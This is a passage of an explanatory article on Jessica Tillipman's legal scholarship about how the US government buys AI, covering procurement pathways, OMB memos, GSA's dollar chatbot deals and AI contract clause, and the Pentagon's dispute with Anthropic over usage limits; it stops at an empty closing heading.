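# Jessica Tillipman on governing AI through federal procurement

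## Tillipman's work and how the US government buys AI

Jessica Tillipman is an American scholar of government procurement law, the rules under which public agencies buy goods and services. She is Associate Dean for Government Procurement Law Studies at the George Washington University Law School, and she writes about how the US government buys artificial intelligence. Her central claim is that the United States now sets a growing part of its AI policy through purchasing contracts. She calls this "regulation by contract", and she thinks contracts are a poor way to make that policy.

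Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a long rulebook on how agencies run competitions, which clauses go into contracts and how the two sides settle disputes. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, also issues policy memos on how agencies must use and buy AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), the main civilian purchasing agency, negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. A contracting officer signs for the government, and much of Tillipman's work concerns what anyone can reasonably expect of that officer.

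### From procurement fraud to AI

Tillipman worked on litigation and fraud before she wrote about AI. According to GW Law's profile *Jessica Tillipman*, she clerked for Judge Lawrence Margolis at the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government, and then practised in the government contracts and white-collar defence groups at the law firm Jenner & Block. As a scholar she has written mostly about corruption, conflicts of interest and debarment, which excludes untrustworthy firms from federal work. She co-edited the *Routledge Handbook of Public Procurement Corruption* (2024) and has testified to Congress several times. Her AI writing reflects this background, often returning to audit rights, documentation and whether anyone could explain a purchase afterwards.

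Tillipman was fairly hopeful about AI at first. *Using AI to Reduce Performance Risk in U.S. Procurement* (Tillipman, 2022) described agencies that were using AI for "responsibility determinations", the checks on whether a company is fit to hold a contract. These involve reviewing past performance, legal settlements, exclusions and terminated contracts, and she expected software to play a critical part. Her essay, which was about AI as a tool for buyers, ran in The Regulatory Review's series *Artificial Intelligence and Procurement* (2022), where Lavi Ben Dor and Cary Coglianese instead proposed procurement standards as a way to make the government use AI responsibly.

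In 2024, Tillipman argued against a proposal by Merve Hickok and Evanna Hu for purchasing requirements meant to stop governments buying AI that ignores human rights. In her reply, part of Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Procure AI Systems That Respect Rights*, she sympathised with the aim but predicted that any such framework would be "doomed to fail" if it gave more work to contracting officers, who are overworked and dwindling in number. She also expected the extra requirements to drive away small and new suppliers. She complained that Hickok and Hu had dismissed these concerns without data, though her own case rests more on experience than figures. She instead suggested the modest steps of publishing in trade journals, going to procurement conferences and talking to the people who do the buying.

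By 2026 she was sounding an alarm. In a podcast interview that GW TAI (2026), the university's trustworthy-AI programme, summarised, she explained that she had begun with AI as a means of reducing procurement risk. Cases of people exploiting AI, and changes in US regulation, turned her towards the contracts themselves, with their commercial terms, limited audit rights and reduced testing. The output was large. GW Law's *Tillipman, Jessica* (2021), a publication list that the school keeps up to date, has at least nine pieces on AI from 2026:

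- "Buying Blind", a law review article on corruption risk in federal AI purchases
- "Governance as a 'Blocker'" and "Twenty-Five Cent AI", two comments in the trade journal *The Government Contractor*, on the Pentagon's AI strategy and on promotional deals
- "Abdicated Judgment", on AI tools that evaluate bids (February)
- "What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?", an explainer (March)
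- four essays in *Lawfare*: "Military AI Policy by Contract" and "The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer" (March), "'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer" (June), and "The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition" (August)

In 2024 Tillipman warned against loading duties onto contracting officers, and in 2026 she wants agencies to secure transparency and audit rights. The two positions fit together because both concern the limits of the procurement workforce. She and Schooner wrote about the neglect of that workforce in 2025, and in *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026) she warned that the Pentagon was handing out more discretion to waive oversight while losing the staff who would exercise it. Tillipman does not put it that way, but if contracting officers cannot take on a human rights checklist, they can hardly be responsible for a country's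 AI policy. However, her remedies need the same scarce staff, because somebody has to negotiate the transparency and audit rights.

### What she claims about contracts

Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, observes that the rules for military AI increasingly come from agreements between the government and individual vendors rather than from statutes or regulations. Unlike those who recommend procurement as a route to AI governance, she calls this arrangement "flexible yet profoundly inadequate".

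Tillipman argues that a contract binds only the parties who signed it and was not designed to provide public deliberation or democratic accountability. It is also less durable than a statute, and the parties can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. She does not dispute that existing law, such as the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, applies to the government whatever a contract contains. But she objects to officials and companies working out in private deals how that law applies to new AI capabilities, and wants Congress and the courts to decide instead.

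### One chatbot, five ways to buy it

How much a contract can do depends heavily on how the agency buys. Tillipman describes the five most common ways agencies buy AI in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, an explainer she wrote for Washington Technology while the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic were in a dispute over limits on military use.

Suppose a benefits agency wants a chatbot for 5,000 caseworkers. The vendor's standard licence forbids customers to let the chatbot decide who is eligible for benefits. The agency wants the right to run its own tests and access to the system's logs, but the licence provides neither.

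The agency can buy the chatbot as ordinary software through a **commercial acquisition** under FAR Part 12, which Tillipman calls the most common pathway for AI. The contract starts from the vendor's standard terms, including its ban on using the chatbot for eligibility decisions. The government can add little beyond what is customary in the market, and the vendor doesn't have to grant it broader usage rights than other customers get. So if the agency asks for test rights and logs, the vendor can refuse or charge for them.

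An agency may get a chatbot through **an upgrade to an existing licence**, as an extra feature in the office software it already uses. Tillipman's examples are Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. The existing agreement then governs the chatbot. To get the chatbot's logs, the agency would have to renegotiate the whole enterprise deal, including email, and in practice the vendor's terms usually stand.

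**An order from the GSA schedule** uses a catalogue of contracts that GSA has already negotiated, so the agency inherits whatever GSA agreed to. The caseworkers' agency generally cannot override the vendor's ban if GSA accepted it, but it also gets any log access that GSA won. Since Tillipman wrote, some of the inherited terms on new GSA contracts have become GSA's own. Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) that GSA had issued an AI clause as a deviation, which is a departure from the standing rules that an agency can use ahead of formal rulemaking. Robles gave the clause's effective date as 19 October in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026).

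In a **negotiated procurement** under FAR Part 15, the agency can put test rights, logs and the ban into its request for proposals and bargain with bidders over them. This gives the agency more room to negotiate than any other FAR pathway on the list. But the process is slow and laborious, so agencies tend to avoid it for AI.

An agency with the legal authority to do so can use an **other transaction agreement (OT)**, which is exempt from the FAR and meant for research, prototypes and some production. The two sides negotiate the terms from scratch. The agency might obtain every right it wants, or the vendor might add restrictions tighter than those in its public licence. In 2025 the Defense Department used OTs for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

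Tillipman concludes from this that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, and that whether they can do so in a given case depends on the procurement pathway, the contract type and the terms negotiated. This contradicts much of the public argument over AI companies and the military. The commercial defaults that hold the agency to the vendor's ban also keep it from getting its logs, and she considers that lack of access the more consequential failure.

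Tillipman's *Abdicated Judgment* (February 2026) uses a case inside procurement itself to show what could happen when logs are missing. An official choosing between competing bids is short of staff and time, so she relies on an AI assistant that scores the proposals and drafts a fifty-page report. She finds no obvious mistakes in the report and adopts it as her decision. A losing bidder then goes to the Court of Federal Claims. The judge will ask for a rational connection between the facts and the choice, a test from the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, and the FAR requires the choice to be the official's own independent judgement. She can recite the scores but can't explain them, because the vendor controls the model and its licence keeps the workings closed. Tillipman borrows Coglianese's term "nested opacity" for this layering of contractual secrecy on a technology that is already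 hard to understand.

The case is hypothetical, and Tillipman accepts that the official could save the decision by writing her own comparison of the bids. Tillipman does not object to tools that summarise or organise. Still, she is more cautious here than in the 2022 essay, which presented software that helped officials judge contractors as mainly beneficial.

### What OMB asked of AI contracts

OMB first set out in full what an AI contract should contain in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), a Biden administration memo numbered M-24-18. It accompanied M-24-10, which covered how agencies use AI. Its strictest requirements applied to AI that could affect people's rights or safety. For those systems, agencies had to get enough information from vendors to monitor performance, and had to consider requiring eight kinds of disclosure, including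 the origin of the training data and results for different demographic groups.

M-24-18 gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to bring contracts for rights- and safety-impacting AI into compliance. For other AI contracts, the requirements applied to solicitations issued from 23 March 2025, 180 days after the memo's date. OMB, by then under President Trump, withdrew the memo on 3 April, eleven days after those requirements took effect.

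OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced M-24-10. It merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI", and kept minimum risk practices for it. It also kept each agency's chief AI officer and annual inventory of AI uses. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, replaced M-24-18. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

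| Contract subject | M-24-18 (2024) | M-25-22 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training commercial models on agency data | Contracts should forbid it permanently | Contracts should forbid it permanently for non-public data, unless the agency explicitly consents |
| Testing | For rights- or safety-impacting AI, vendors allow real-world tests or supply results | Agencies test before award where practicable; vendors allow independent evaluation or run tests under close watch |
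| Disclosing test results | Contracts must not stop agencies from disclosing them | Contracts must not stop agencies from disclosing them *internally* |
| Serious malfunctions | Where practicable, vendors report within 72 hours, or in a timely manner depending on severity | No equivalent |
| General-use generative AI | Vendors label realistic synthetic media, work to prevent harmful output and document adversarial testing | No specific terms; OMB plans a "playbook" |
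| Biometric systems | Terms on lawful data collection and accuracy across groups | No specific terms; OMB plans a "playbook" |
| Switching vendors | Knowledge transfer, portable data and models, open pricing | Largely the same |
| Country of origin | No preference | Agencies favour American-made AI |

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* seems right about the general framework. A buyer reading M-25-22 would still know to ask about data, testing and the cost of switching vendors. But the provisions that were lost mostly concerned generative AI, which most agencies were about to buy. A chatbot vendor no longer had to expect a contract clause on incident reports or on its adversarial tests.

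Both memos also have the same gaps. They bind agencies, so a vendor has no obligations under them until its contract includes their terms. They exempt common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. OMB's test is whether AI is a primary purpose of the product, and a chatbot added through a licence upgrade is a borderline case. Neither memo covers the intelligence agencies or AI that is part of a national security system. That exemption covers much of the military AI that Tillipman writes about, which is one reason individual agreements matter so much there.

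### Commercial first

While OMB was telling agencies which contract terms to get, other policies were steering them towards the purchasing pathways where those terms are hardest to secure. In April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14271, which requires agencies to buy commercially available products and services to the maximum extent practicable, a preference Congress had written into law in 1994. Executive Order 14275, signed the same month, began an overhaul of the FAR that includes a broad rollback of requirements not set by statute. The administration described the overhaul as the most significant reform in the FAR's 41 years. The AI Action Plan followed in July and took what Tillipman calls a deregulatory posture, putting speed and innovation ahead of new governance duties.

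Also in July, OMB moved to concentrate purchasing in GSA. Arnold & Porter's *OMB issues guidance to support smart aggressive consolidation* (2025) explained that the FAR had until then only encouraged agencies to use existing government-wide contracts, and that OMB announced it would require them to do so when those contracts met their needs. In April 2026, OMB continued to push agencies toward commercial products and services with another memo, M-26-12. SmallGovCon's *OMB Continues Push for Commercial Products and Services* reported OMB's finding that more than two-thirds of contract spending in fiscal 2024 had gone to non-commercial products and services. Washington Technology's *OMB seeks details from agencies on their commercial buying, or lack thereof* (2026) reported that agencies now had to account for their compliance and that non-commercial purchases would need approval.

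In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman argues that the effects of these changes are cumulative. Each time a default is removed from the rules, more depends on what the parties negotiate, and the faster pathways leave them less time to negotiate.

She criticizes GSA more bluntly. In *Abdicated Judgment*, she writes that M-25-22 "professes a commitment" to responsible AI procurement, and that GSA undermines that commitment by signing below-market, enterprise-wide agreements with leading AI companies on standard commercial terms. In her account, the low prices attract agencies and leave them without the leverage to ask for transparency, data rights or continued monitoring.

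M-25-22 itself gives her some support. In it, OMB suggests that agencies reward vendors that, among other things, set uniform, public prices and avoid bulk deals or exclusive discounts that concentrate spending on one supplier. A government-wide promotional price is hard to reconcile with those criteria, but they are optional, so GSA broke no rule by ignoring them. Central buying also doesn't have to produce weak terms. An agency that buys for the whole civilian government has more bargaining power than any of its customers, and GSA's clause of October 2026 is evidence that it will depart from commercial terms when it wants to.

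## Commercial licence terms, data rights and dependence on vendors

Tillipman's main case against buying AI on the seller's terms is "Buying Blind", a 2026 article in the *Public Contract Law Journal*. She argues that the government buys AI without adequate transparency, audit rights or testing requirements, and that this raises the risk of corruption. Whatever an agency fails to secure in the contract becomes an operational problem later, when more of its work runs on the software.

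A commercial licence could make corruption in bid evaluation harder to investigate. If someone secretly biased an evaluation tool towards one bidder, the evidence would be in the tool's configuration and logs, and under a standard commercial licence the agency may have no right to see either. Investigators would then have only the scores, with nobody to question about how they were produced.

In "Abdicated Judgment", the official adopted an AI tool's evaluation of the bids and then couldn't explain the award in court. This is much the same problem, without any corruption. Tillipman considers the objection that officials have always relied on evaluation teams without reconstructing their reasoning, which courts allow. But an official can ask a human evaluator why a proposal scored badly, and ask her to reconsider if the answer makes no sense. With a proprietary tool, the agency may lack both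 the contractual right and the technical skill to do this. The tool also produces the tables and narratives that courts expect in the record, so the file looks fuller even though it explains less about the award.

Tillipman wants agencies to secure enough information to understand how a tool applies the stated criteria. The tool should give readable reasons that follow those criteria and refer to what the proposals contain, and evaluators should have a real ability to change or reject its conclusions. She thinks vendors could already license tools on these terms, but agencies rarely press them. No acquisition rule requires agencies to do so, since as of October 2026 none governed how they use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

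"Buying Blind" also prioritises the remedies that would be easiest to adopt. In it, Tillipman rejects the idea that governance hinders innovation, a premise she finds throughout current federal policy. She thinks agencies will keep using AI in the long run only if they trust it and the market that supplies it.

### Chatbots for a dollar

Agencies have little reason to negotiate over audit rights when a product is almost free. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that it would offer ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency through OneGov, its programme of government-wide deals with technology companies. Similar offers followed for Claude, Gemini, Grok and others, for $0 to $1 per agency. Perplexity charged $0.25, the price in the title of Tillipman's comment "Twenty-Five Cent AI".

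Tillipman compares these prices to a shop's loss leaders. The FAR calls the practice "buying-in", or offering a price below cost in the expectation of recovering the loss later, for example through follow-on contracts. While the price is low, staff build their routines around the chatbot and the agency becomes less able to do the work in other ways. The agency could still switch to a rival product, but would have to undo months of habit. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quoted her telling a webinar that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account, with all its projects.

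By renewal, the vendor knows how hard it would be for the agency to leave. Exit rights that the agency didn't secure at the start are then hard to get, and Tillipman predicted that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". She found from resellers' published prices that the increase after a promotion could be substantial. She also found that most renewal terms weren't public. She recommended that vendors commit to later prices before agencies adopt a product, that agencies limit pilots and track their dependence on vendors, and that GSA require vendors to disclose their long-term terms to join OneGov.

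GSA responds that OneGov saves money and increases the government's bargaining power. Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, told the same webinar in August 2026 that OneGov had saved $1.6 billion. She argued that when agencies buy separately, they duplicate purchases, get different terms and lose leverage. The next month, GSA (2026) put the savings at $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI agreements that had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million employees.

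That works out at $400 per employee with access. GSA's announcement gives no baseline for the figure. If GSA compared the promotional prices with list prices, much of the saving is on subscriptions that agencies would never have bought at full price. The figure also covers only the promotional period, while Tillipman objects to what comes afterwards. Stanton's better argument may be that the deals let agencies try the technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. Tillipman's framework would reduce this benefit somewhat by restricting pilots.

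The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini deals were all due to expire on 30 September 2026, and GSA had announced no plan for them as late as August. In the event, it replaced or extended all three:

- **ChatGPT** moved to usage-based pricing from 1 October, at 50% off, with no minimum order. The offer runs to the end of 2028.
- **Claude** got a one-month extension at the old price, as Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, reported. On 27 October GSA announced a 40% discount on usage, again with no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.
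- **Gemini** was still $0.47 per agency on GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated on 25 November (the initials stand for "super intelligence"). That price lasts until February 2027.

Tillipman was right that a very different price would follow the nearly free period. Two of the three vendors now charge for every use, after a year in which agencies got used to paying a flat dollar. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reported that Claude usage across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. That growth benefits a vendor that has just switched to metered billing, though it could also be expected if staff found the product useful.

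Tillipman's prediction about leverage looks too strong. OpenAI's renewal incorporates GSA's AI terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post drawing on GSA's summary of the deal, it also includes most-favoured pricing, a duty to give GSA data on usage and savings, and a review after one year. Some of this is close to what she had recommended. But it was GSA that won these terms, and its customer agencies had little time to act on them. GSA announced the OpenAI deal 20 days before the old one ran out, and the Anthropic deal four days before the end of the extension. An agency that wanted to budget for a switch would have had to decide before it knew the price of staying with its current vendor.

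### Three versions of a clause

The AI terms in the OpenAI deal point to GSA's other response to weak commercial licences, a standard contract clause (GSAR 552.239-7001). GSA issued the first draft on 6 March 2026, in connection with an update to its schedule contracts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, Tillipman (2026) thought the draft read more like a custom defence contract than a commercial one. She agreed with GSA that the status quo was untenable, but objected that the clause combined needed protections for government data with rules on refusals, neutrality, American sourcing and upstream suppliers.

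GSA published a much narrower draft on 17 June and held a listening session in July. It received more than 75 comments over the summer and released the final text at the end of September.

| | March draft | June draft | In force from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | AI of every kind | Large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and "incidental" uses | LLM products that the government buys, where the LLM is a material feature |
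| "Government usage context" | Undefined | Undefined | Defined |
| Vendor's own material | Vendor keeps its base model; rights in improvements and feedback tied to government data pass to the government | Express protection for the vendor's pre-existing data | Protection also covers data the vendor developed independently of the contract |

The final clause, as Will reported, expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI in them, which matters for the benefits agency that got its chatbot through an upgrade to its office software. That case was borderline under OMB's memo M-25-22. Contracting officers can choose whether to add the clause to existing contracts. Because the clause is a deviation, it lasts only until GSA rescinds it or replaces it with a formal rule.

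### What a vendor learns from use

In her article on the March draft, Tillipman distinguishes three kinds of information that accumulate as people use a chatbot. Telemetry is the operational data that a vendor needs to keep the service running, such as response times, crashes and computing power used. "Data dust" is information about users' behaviour, including what they ask about, which answers they reject and which features they use repeatedly. Feedback consists of users' corrections and comments.

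Telemetry is mostly harmless, and a sensible buyer would let the vendor have it. But a vendor can learn from data dust what an agency is working on, where it lacks skills and what it may want to buy next. The vendor can use that knowledge in its product plans, prices and next bid, and the agency may never find out. Tillipman thinks existing procurement integrity rules were not designed for insight that accumulates continuously. A pattern of corrections in user feedback may also reveal an agency's priorities, but a user who flags an invented citation is mainly helping everyone else who uses the product.

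This is why a vendor's promise not to train on customer data protects less than it seems to. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, points out that the promise may rule out only training or fine-tuning a model on specified inputs and outputs. A vendor could keep it and still store and analyse the record of how 5,000 caseworkers use its chatbot.

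GSA's drafts went much further. They counted logs, metadata and derivative data as government data, and they barred vendors from using any of it to improve products for other customers or to guide their sales and business strategy. Vendors objected that this amounted to ordering them to forget what they had learned on the job. Tillipman replied in March that the data is sensitive and the lessons come from government workflows, so a vendor that kept using them would have an unfair advantage in the next competition. She accepted part of the complaint, because the ban treated routine exchanges the same way as sensitive ones.

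Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the government, wanted GSA to withdraw the clause. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quoted Palantir's argument that the obligations were "fundamentally incompatible with customary practices" in the commercial AI market. Tillipman doesn't think this argument is decisive, because the government may decide that protecting its data justifies stricter terms than other customers get. But it then has to pay for them, since vendors may need separate systems, new controls and commitments from their own suppliers. The restrictions also need clear limits so that vendors can price them and contracting officers can enforce them.

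### Where staff give up on a task

The March and June drafts both left that boundary unclear. They excluded technical, system-level data from protection, but only if it contained no "government usage context", a phrase GSA didn't define. The June draft's examples of technical data were performance metrics, token counts and processing times, any of which could be protected or excluded. At the July listening session, some commenters proposed excluding metadata and logs entirely, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. That would be easy to administer, but it would leave most data dust unprotected.

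Tillipman instead proposed three questions about the particular record. One of her examples is data on where users abandon a task. Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers use their chatbot to draft replies to appeals, and the vendor logs each time one of them closes an unfinished draft.

1. *Does the record exist in this form because the government used the system under this contract?* Yes. Without the caseworkers there would be no entry.
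2. *Does it reveal how the government works, and not only how the system performed?* A single entry probably doesn't. The caseworker may have gone to lunch, or the chatbot may have frozen.
3. *If no single record does, do the records together support a material inference about the government's nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods?* Suppose 2,000 entries show that staff give up at the step that cites regulations, mostly in the last week of the month. The vendor could infer that the agency has a monthly backlog and that its staff don't trust the chatbot on the law. Both would be useful to know before bidding for the agency's next contract.

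So the logs count as usage context, and the clause protects them. If the vendor kept only the average session length across all its customers, that figure would reveal nothing about the agency, and the vendor could use it freely. This distinction can't be drawn from a list of data types, because protection depends on how the vendor stores and combines the records.

GSA adopted the idea. The final clause defines "government usage context", as Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains. The term covers records that exist because the government used the LLM under the contract and that, alone or in the aggregate, reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic business. This is essentially Tillipman's test. She told Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, that she was "obviously thrilled" but that a lot of work remained. The episode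 somewhat weakens her claim that contracts offer no public deliberation, because GSA took two rounds of comments on the clause and changed it in response, which is more public input than a privately negotiated agreement gets.

The definition leaves open two questions she raised in August. It refers to "the Government", so it's unclear whether a vendor should consider what records reveal about one agency or about the government as a whole. It also sets no threshold for a "material" inference.

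Agencies may also find it hard to check how a vendor has classified records, because the vendor sorts them first, inside its own systems. Tillipman noted that the June draft did not require the vendor to document how it had done so. Under the final clause, Wiley reports, contractors demonstrate compliance through flow-downs, subcontractor attestations and documented due diligence. An agency could receive all of these and still not know that its vendor had classified the abandonment logs as telemetry.

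### Lessons, ownership and exit

A vendor may learn something from the logs even if everyone agrees that they are protected. Tillipman imagines a contract that requires the vendor to study where users abandon a workflow and to improve it for the agency. Its engineers might discover that people give up when they have to enter the same information twice. They can't use the logs, or probably a written finding based on them, to improve the commercial product. It is less clear whether they can apply the general lesson when they design other forms, since it contains nothing specific to the government and the vendor may have learned it from other customers too. The June draft had no rule for when applying such a lesson stops counting as a use of government data.

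Tillipman borrows from the FAR's rules on organisational conflicts of interest to fill the gap. One kind of conflict arises when a company's work under a contract gives it access to nonpublic information that would help it in a later federal competition. Contracting officers look for hard facts showing such access, then ask whether the company has done enough to neutralise the advantage. She would apply similar reasoning to AI. If the same people or systems handle government data and general product development, the government could infer that the vendor used the data in a prohibited way. The vendor could rebut this with dated product plans, separate teams or other evidence of independent development.

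Tillipman acknowledges that the analogy to conflict-of-interest rules is imperfect. Those rules require a connection to a later federal competition, but a vendor can profit from what it learns by selling a better product to other customers. GSA would therefore have to write its own rule on generalised lessons. Her proposal would also be easier to follow for a large company with a separate government division than for a start-up whose five engineers work on everything. Will, who noted that the new definition resembles her test, reported no equivalent of the conflict-of-interest rule among GSA's changes.

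GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), took a blunter approach by giving the government ownership of all government data and custom developments. The contractor received only a limited licence, and any rights it acquired in improvements, feedback or derivative works tied to government data passed to the government automatically.

Tillipman objects that restricting use and claiming ownership are different legal tools. A restriction lets the vendor hold the logs but forbids it to use them to plan sales. Under government ownership, the vendor needs permission for any use, so the government doesn't have to prove misuse. She concedes that this is an advantage, but argues that much of what vendors gain, such as an insight into what caseworkers want, isn't a separate thing that anyone can own or hand back. Ownership of custom configurations built for an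 agency seems reasonable to her, but for the rest she prefers limits on use, backed by audit rights and portability.

She admits that most agencies lack the staff to enforce those alternatives. This supports ownership more strongly than she acknowledges, because an understaffed agency benefits most from a default that works without an audit. GSA has nonetheless moved towards her position. The June draft expressly protected contractors' pre-existing "background data", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The software industry group BSA still complained that the draft impeded contractors' intellectual property rights, and the final clause widened the protection.

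Tillipman sides firmly with GSA on exit rights. She uses "portability" to mean that an agency can recreate its essential data, relationships and workflows with another provider. She supported the March draft's requirement for open data formats and interfaces, and its ban on proprietary formats that need an extra licence. She opposed a further ban on proprietary technologies that create dependence on a vendor, because it would dictate how companies build their products. The June draft kept duties on portability and interoperability. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) noted that the draft also required contractors to delete government data securely at the end of a contract and certify the deletion in writing.

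With such terms, the benefits agency could take its prompts and documents to a new vendor and be fairly confident that the old one hadn't kept copies. The terms would do much less to reduce the agency's dependence on a chatbot that 5,000 caseworkers have spent a year getting used to. "Twenty-Five Cent AI" is mostly about that kind of dependence.

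## Whether contracts can limit military use of AI

The vendor terms that hinder civilian agencies can also stop the military from doing things a vendor objects to. In two articles from March 2026, Tillipman concluded that such terms achieve little. She wrote them during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified networks.

### From memo to blacklist

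On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo. According to Tillipman, it gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that standard, the military can use a system for any lawful purpose, regardless of the vendor's own policies. Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that could interfere with lawful military work.

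In *Governance as a "Blocker"*, her comment on the memo, Tillipman objects that Hegseth treated testing, security authorisations and contracting procedures as obstacles that a new Barrier Removal Board could waive. Oversight then becomes an exception that somebody has to argue for. She adds that "any lawful use" terms make the government responsible for managing risks that the vendor's restrictions used to cover.

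Anthropic's usage policy for the military permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction, and Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

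On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

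Many commentators asked whether a company should be able to restrict the military. Tillipman replied in Washington Technology that contractors do this to the government "all the time", which is a good answer to anyone who thought Anthropic had done something legally strange. Her reply doesn't settle whether a vendor should have a say over surveillance or weapons. She accepts that this is a legitimate question but thinks it distracts from a more basic problem, which is that contracts are a bad place to decide such things.

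### One company's promise

Her first premise is that a contract binds only those who signed it. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic. A statute against mass surveillance would still have applied to that work under the new vendors, but Anthropic's prohibition did not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected his own company to face the same pressure. He told staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted.

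Tillipman also argues that contracts lack public deliberation. OpenAI amended its surveillance terms within days of announcing the deal, after employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position and users organised a boycott. Altman published the new language on X on 2 March. The public clearly had some influence, but only because OpenAI rushed to protect its reputation, and people had not seen the full agreement.

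Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, goes further. He agrees with Anthropic's two restrictions but thinks that private limits reduce the pressure for legislation. If the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions, he argues, they would have taken effect quietly and no legislator would have held a hearing. He answers those who think it unrealistic to wait for Congress by citing the Church Committee, whose exposure of domestic spying in the 1970s led to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978.

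That single example shows that exposure can produce a law, but not that a contractual limit would have prevented one. A private restriction might also do some good in the years before Congress acts. Tillipman's argument doesn't depend on Gantt's stronger claim, because she only needs to show that contracts are insufficient.

### A query about an arms dealer

OpenAI's agreement permits "all lawful purposes" and ties its limits on surveillance and weapons to existing laws and Pentagon policy. Anthropic wanted exceptions that would apply even to uses the government considered lawful. Tillipman thinks this difference determines who interprets the limits. Under OpenAI's terms, the Pentagon does, at least at the moment of use.

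The amended surveillance term is the best test of this. It provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons or nationals. Suppose a military analyst asks the model to identify everyone in regular contact with a foreign arms dealer, using intercepted messages that the military lawfully holds. The model returns forty names, including those of six Americans, with a summary of each person's movements and associates.

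Whether this breaches the contract depends first on the meaning of "consistent with applicable laws". The phrase might only reinforce a prohibition that covers even lawful searches, in which case the six profiles could be a breach even if the Pentagon's lawyers had approved the search. Or it might limit the prohibition to what the law already forbids, so that the lawyers' conclusion that the search complies with FISA would settle the question. Tillipman finds the wording unclear, but thinks the rest of the published language favours the second reading.

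The word "intentionally" narrows the term again. The analyst was looking for an arms dealer's network, and the Americans turned up in it. If only purposeful monitoring of Americans counts, the six profiles are an incidental output and the contract permits them. If the analyst then asked for more detail about one of the six, the government could still describe the request as part of the foreign inquiry. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". She would either define domestic surveillance to cover foreseeable incidental outputs or have those outputs trigger a control. Here, the system might withhold the six profiles until a reviewer approved their release.

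Some qualifier is probably unavoidable, because a model that could never mention an American would be of little use for foreign intelligence. But nobody has defined this qualifier.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quoted Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell saying that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". If the law forbids everything Anthropic was worried about, Anthropic's exception would have restricted the Pentagon very little. But Amodei was concerned about surveillance that the law might permit, such as assembling profiles from data the government already holds.

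Other parts of OpenAI's deal look firmer. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. That is much easier to check because it depends on who the user is, not what the user intended. OpenAI also says that the contract holds the government to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", even if they are later loosened. Tillipman says this would be a real restriction, but she found only limited support for it in the published text, mainly that it cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date.

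### Months later

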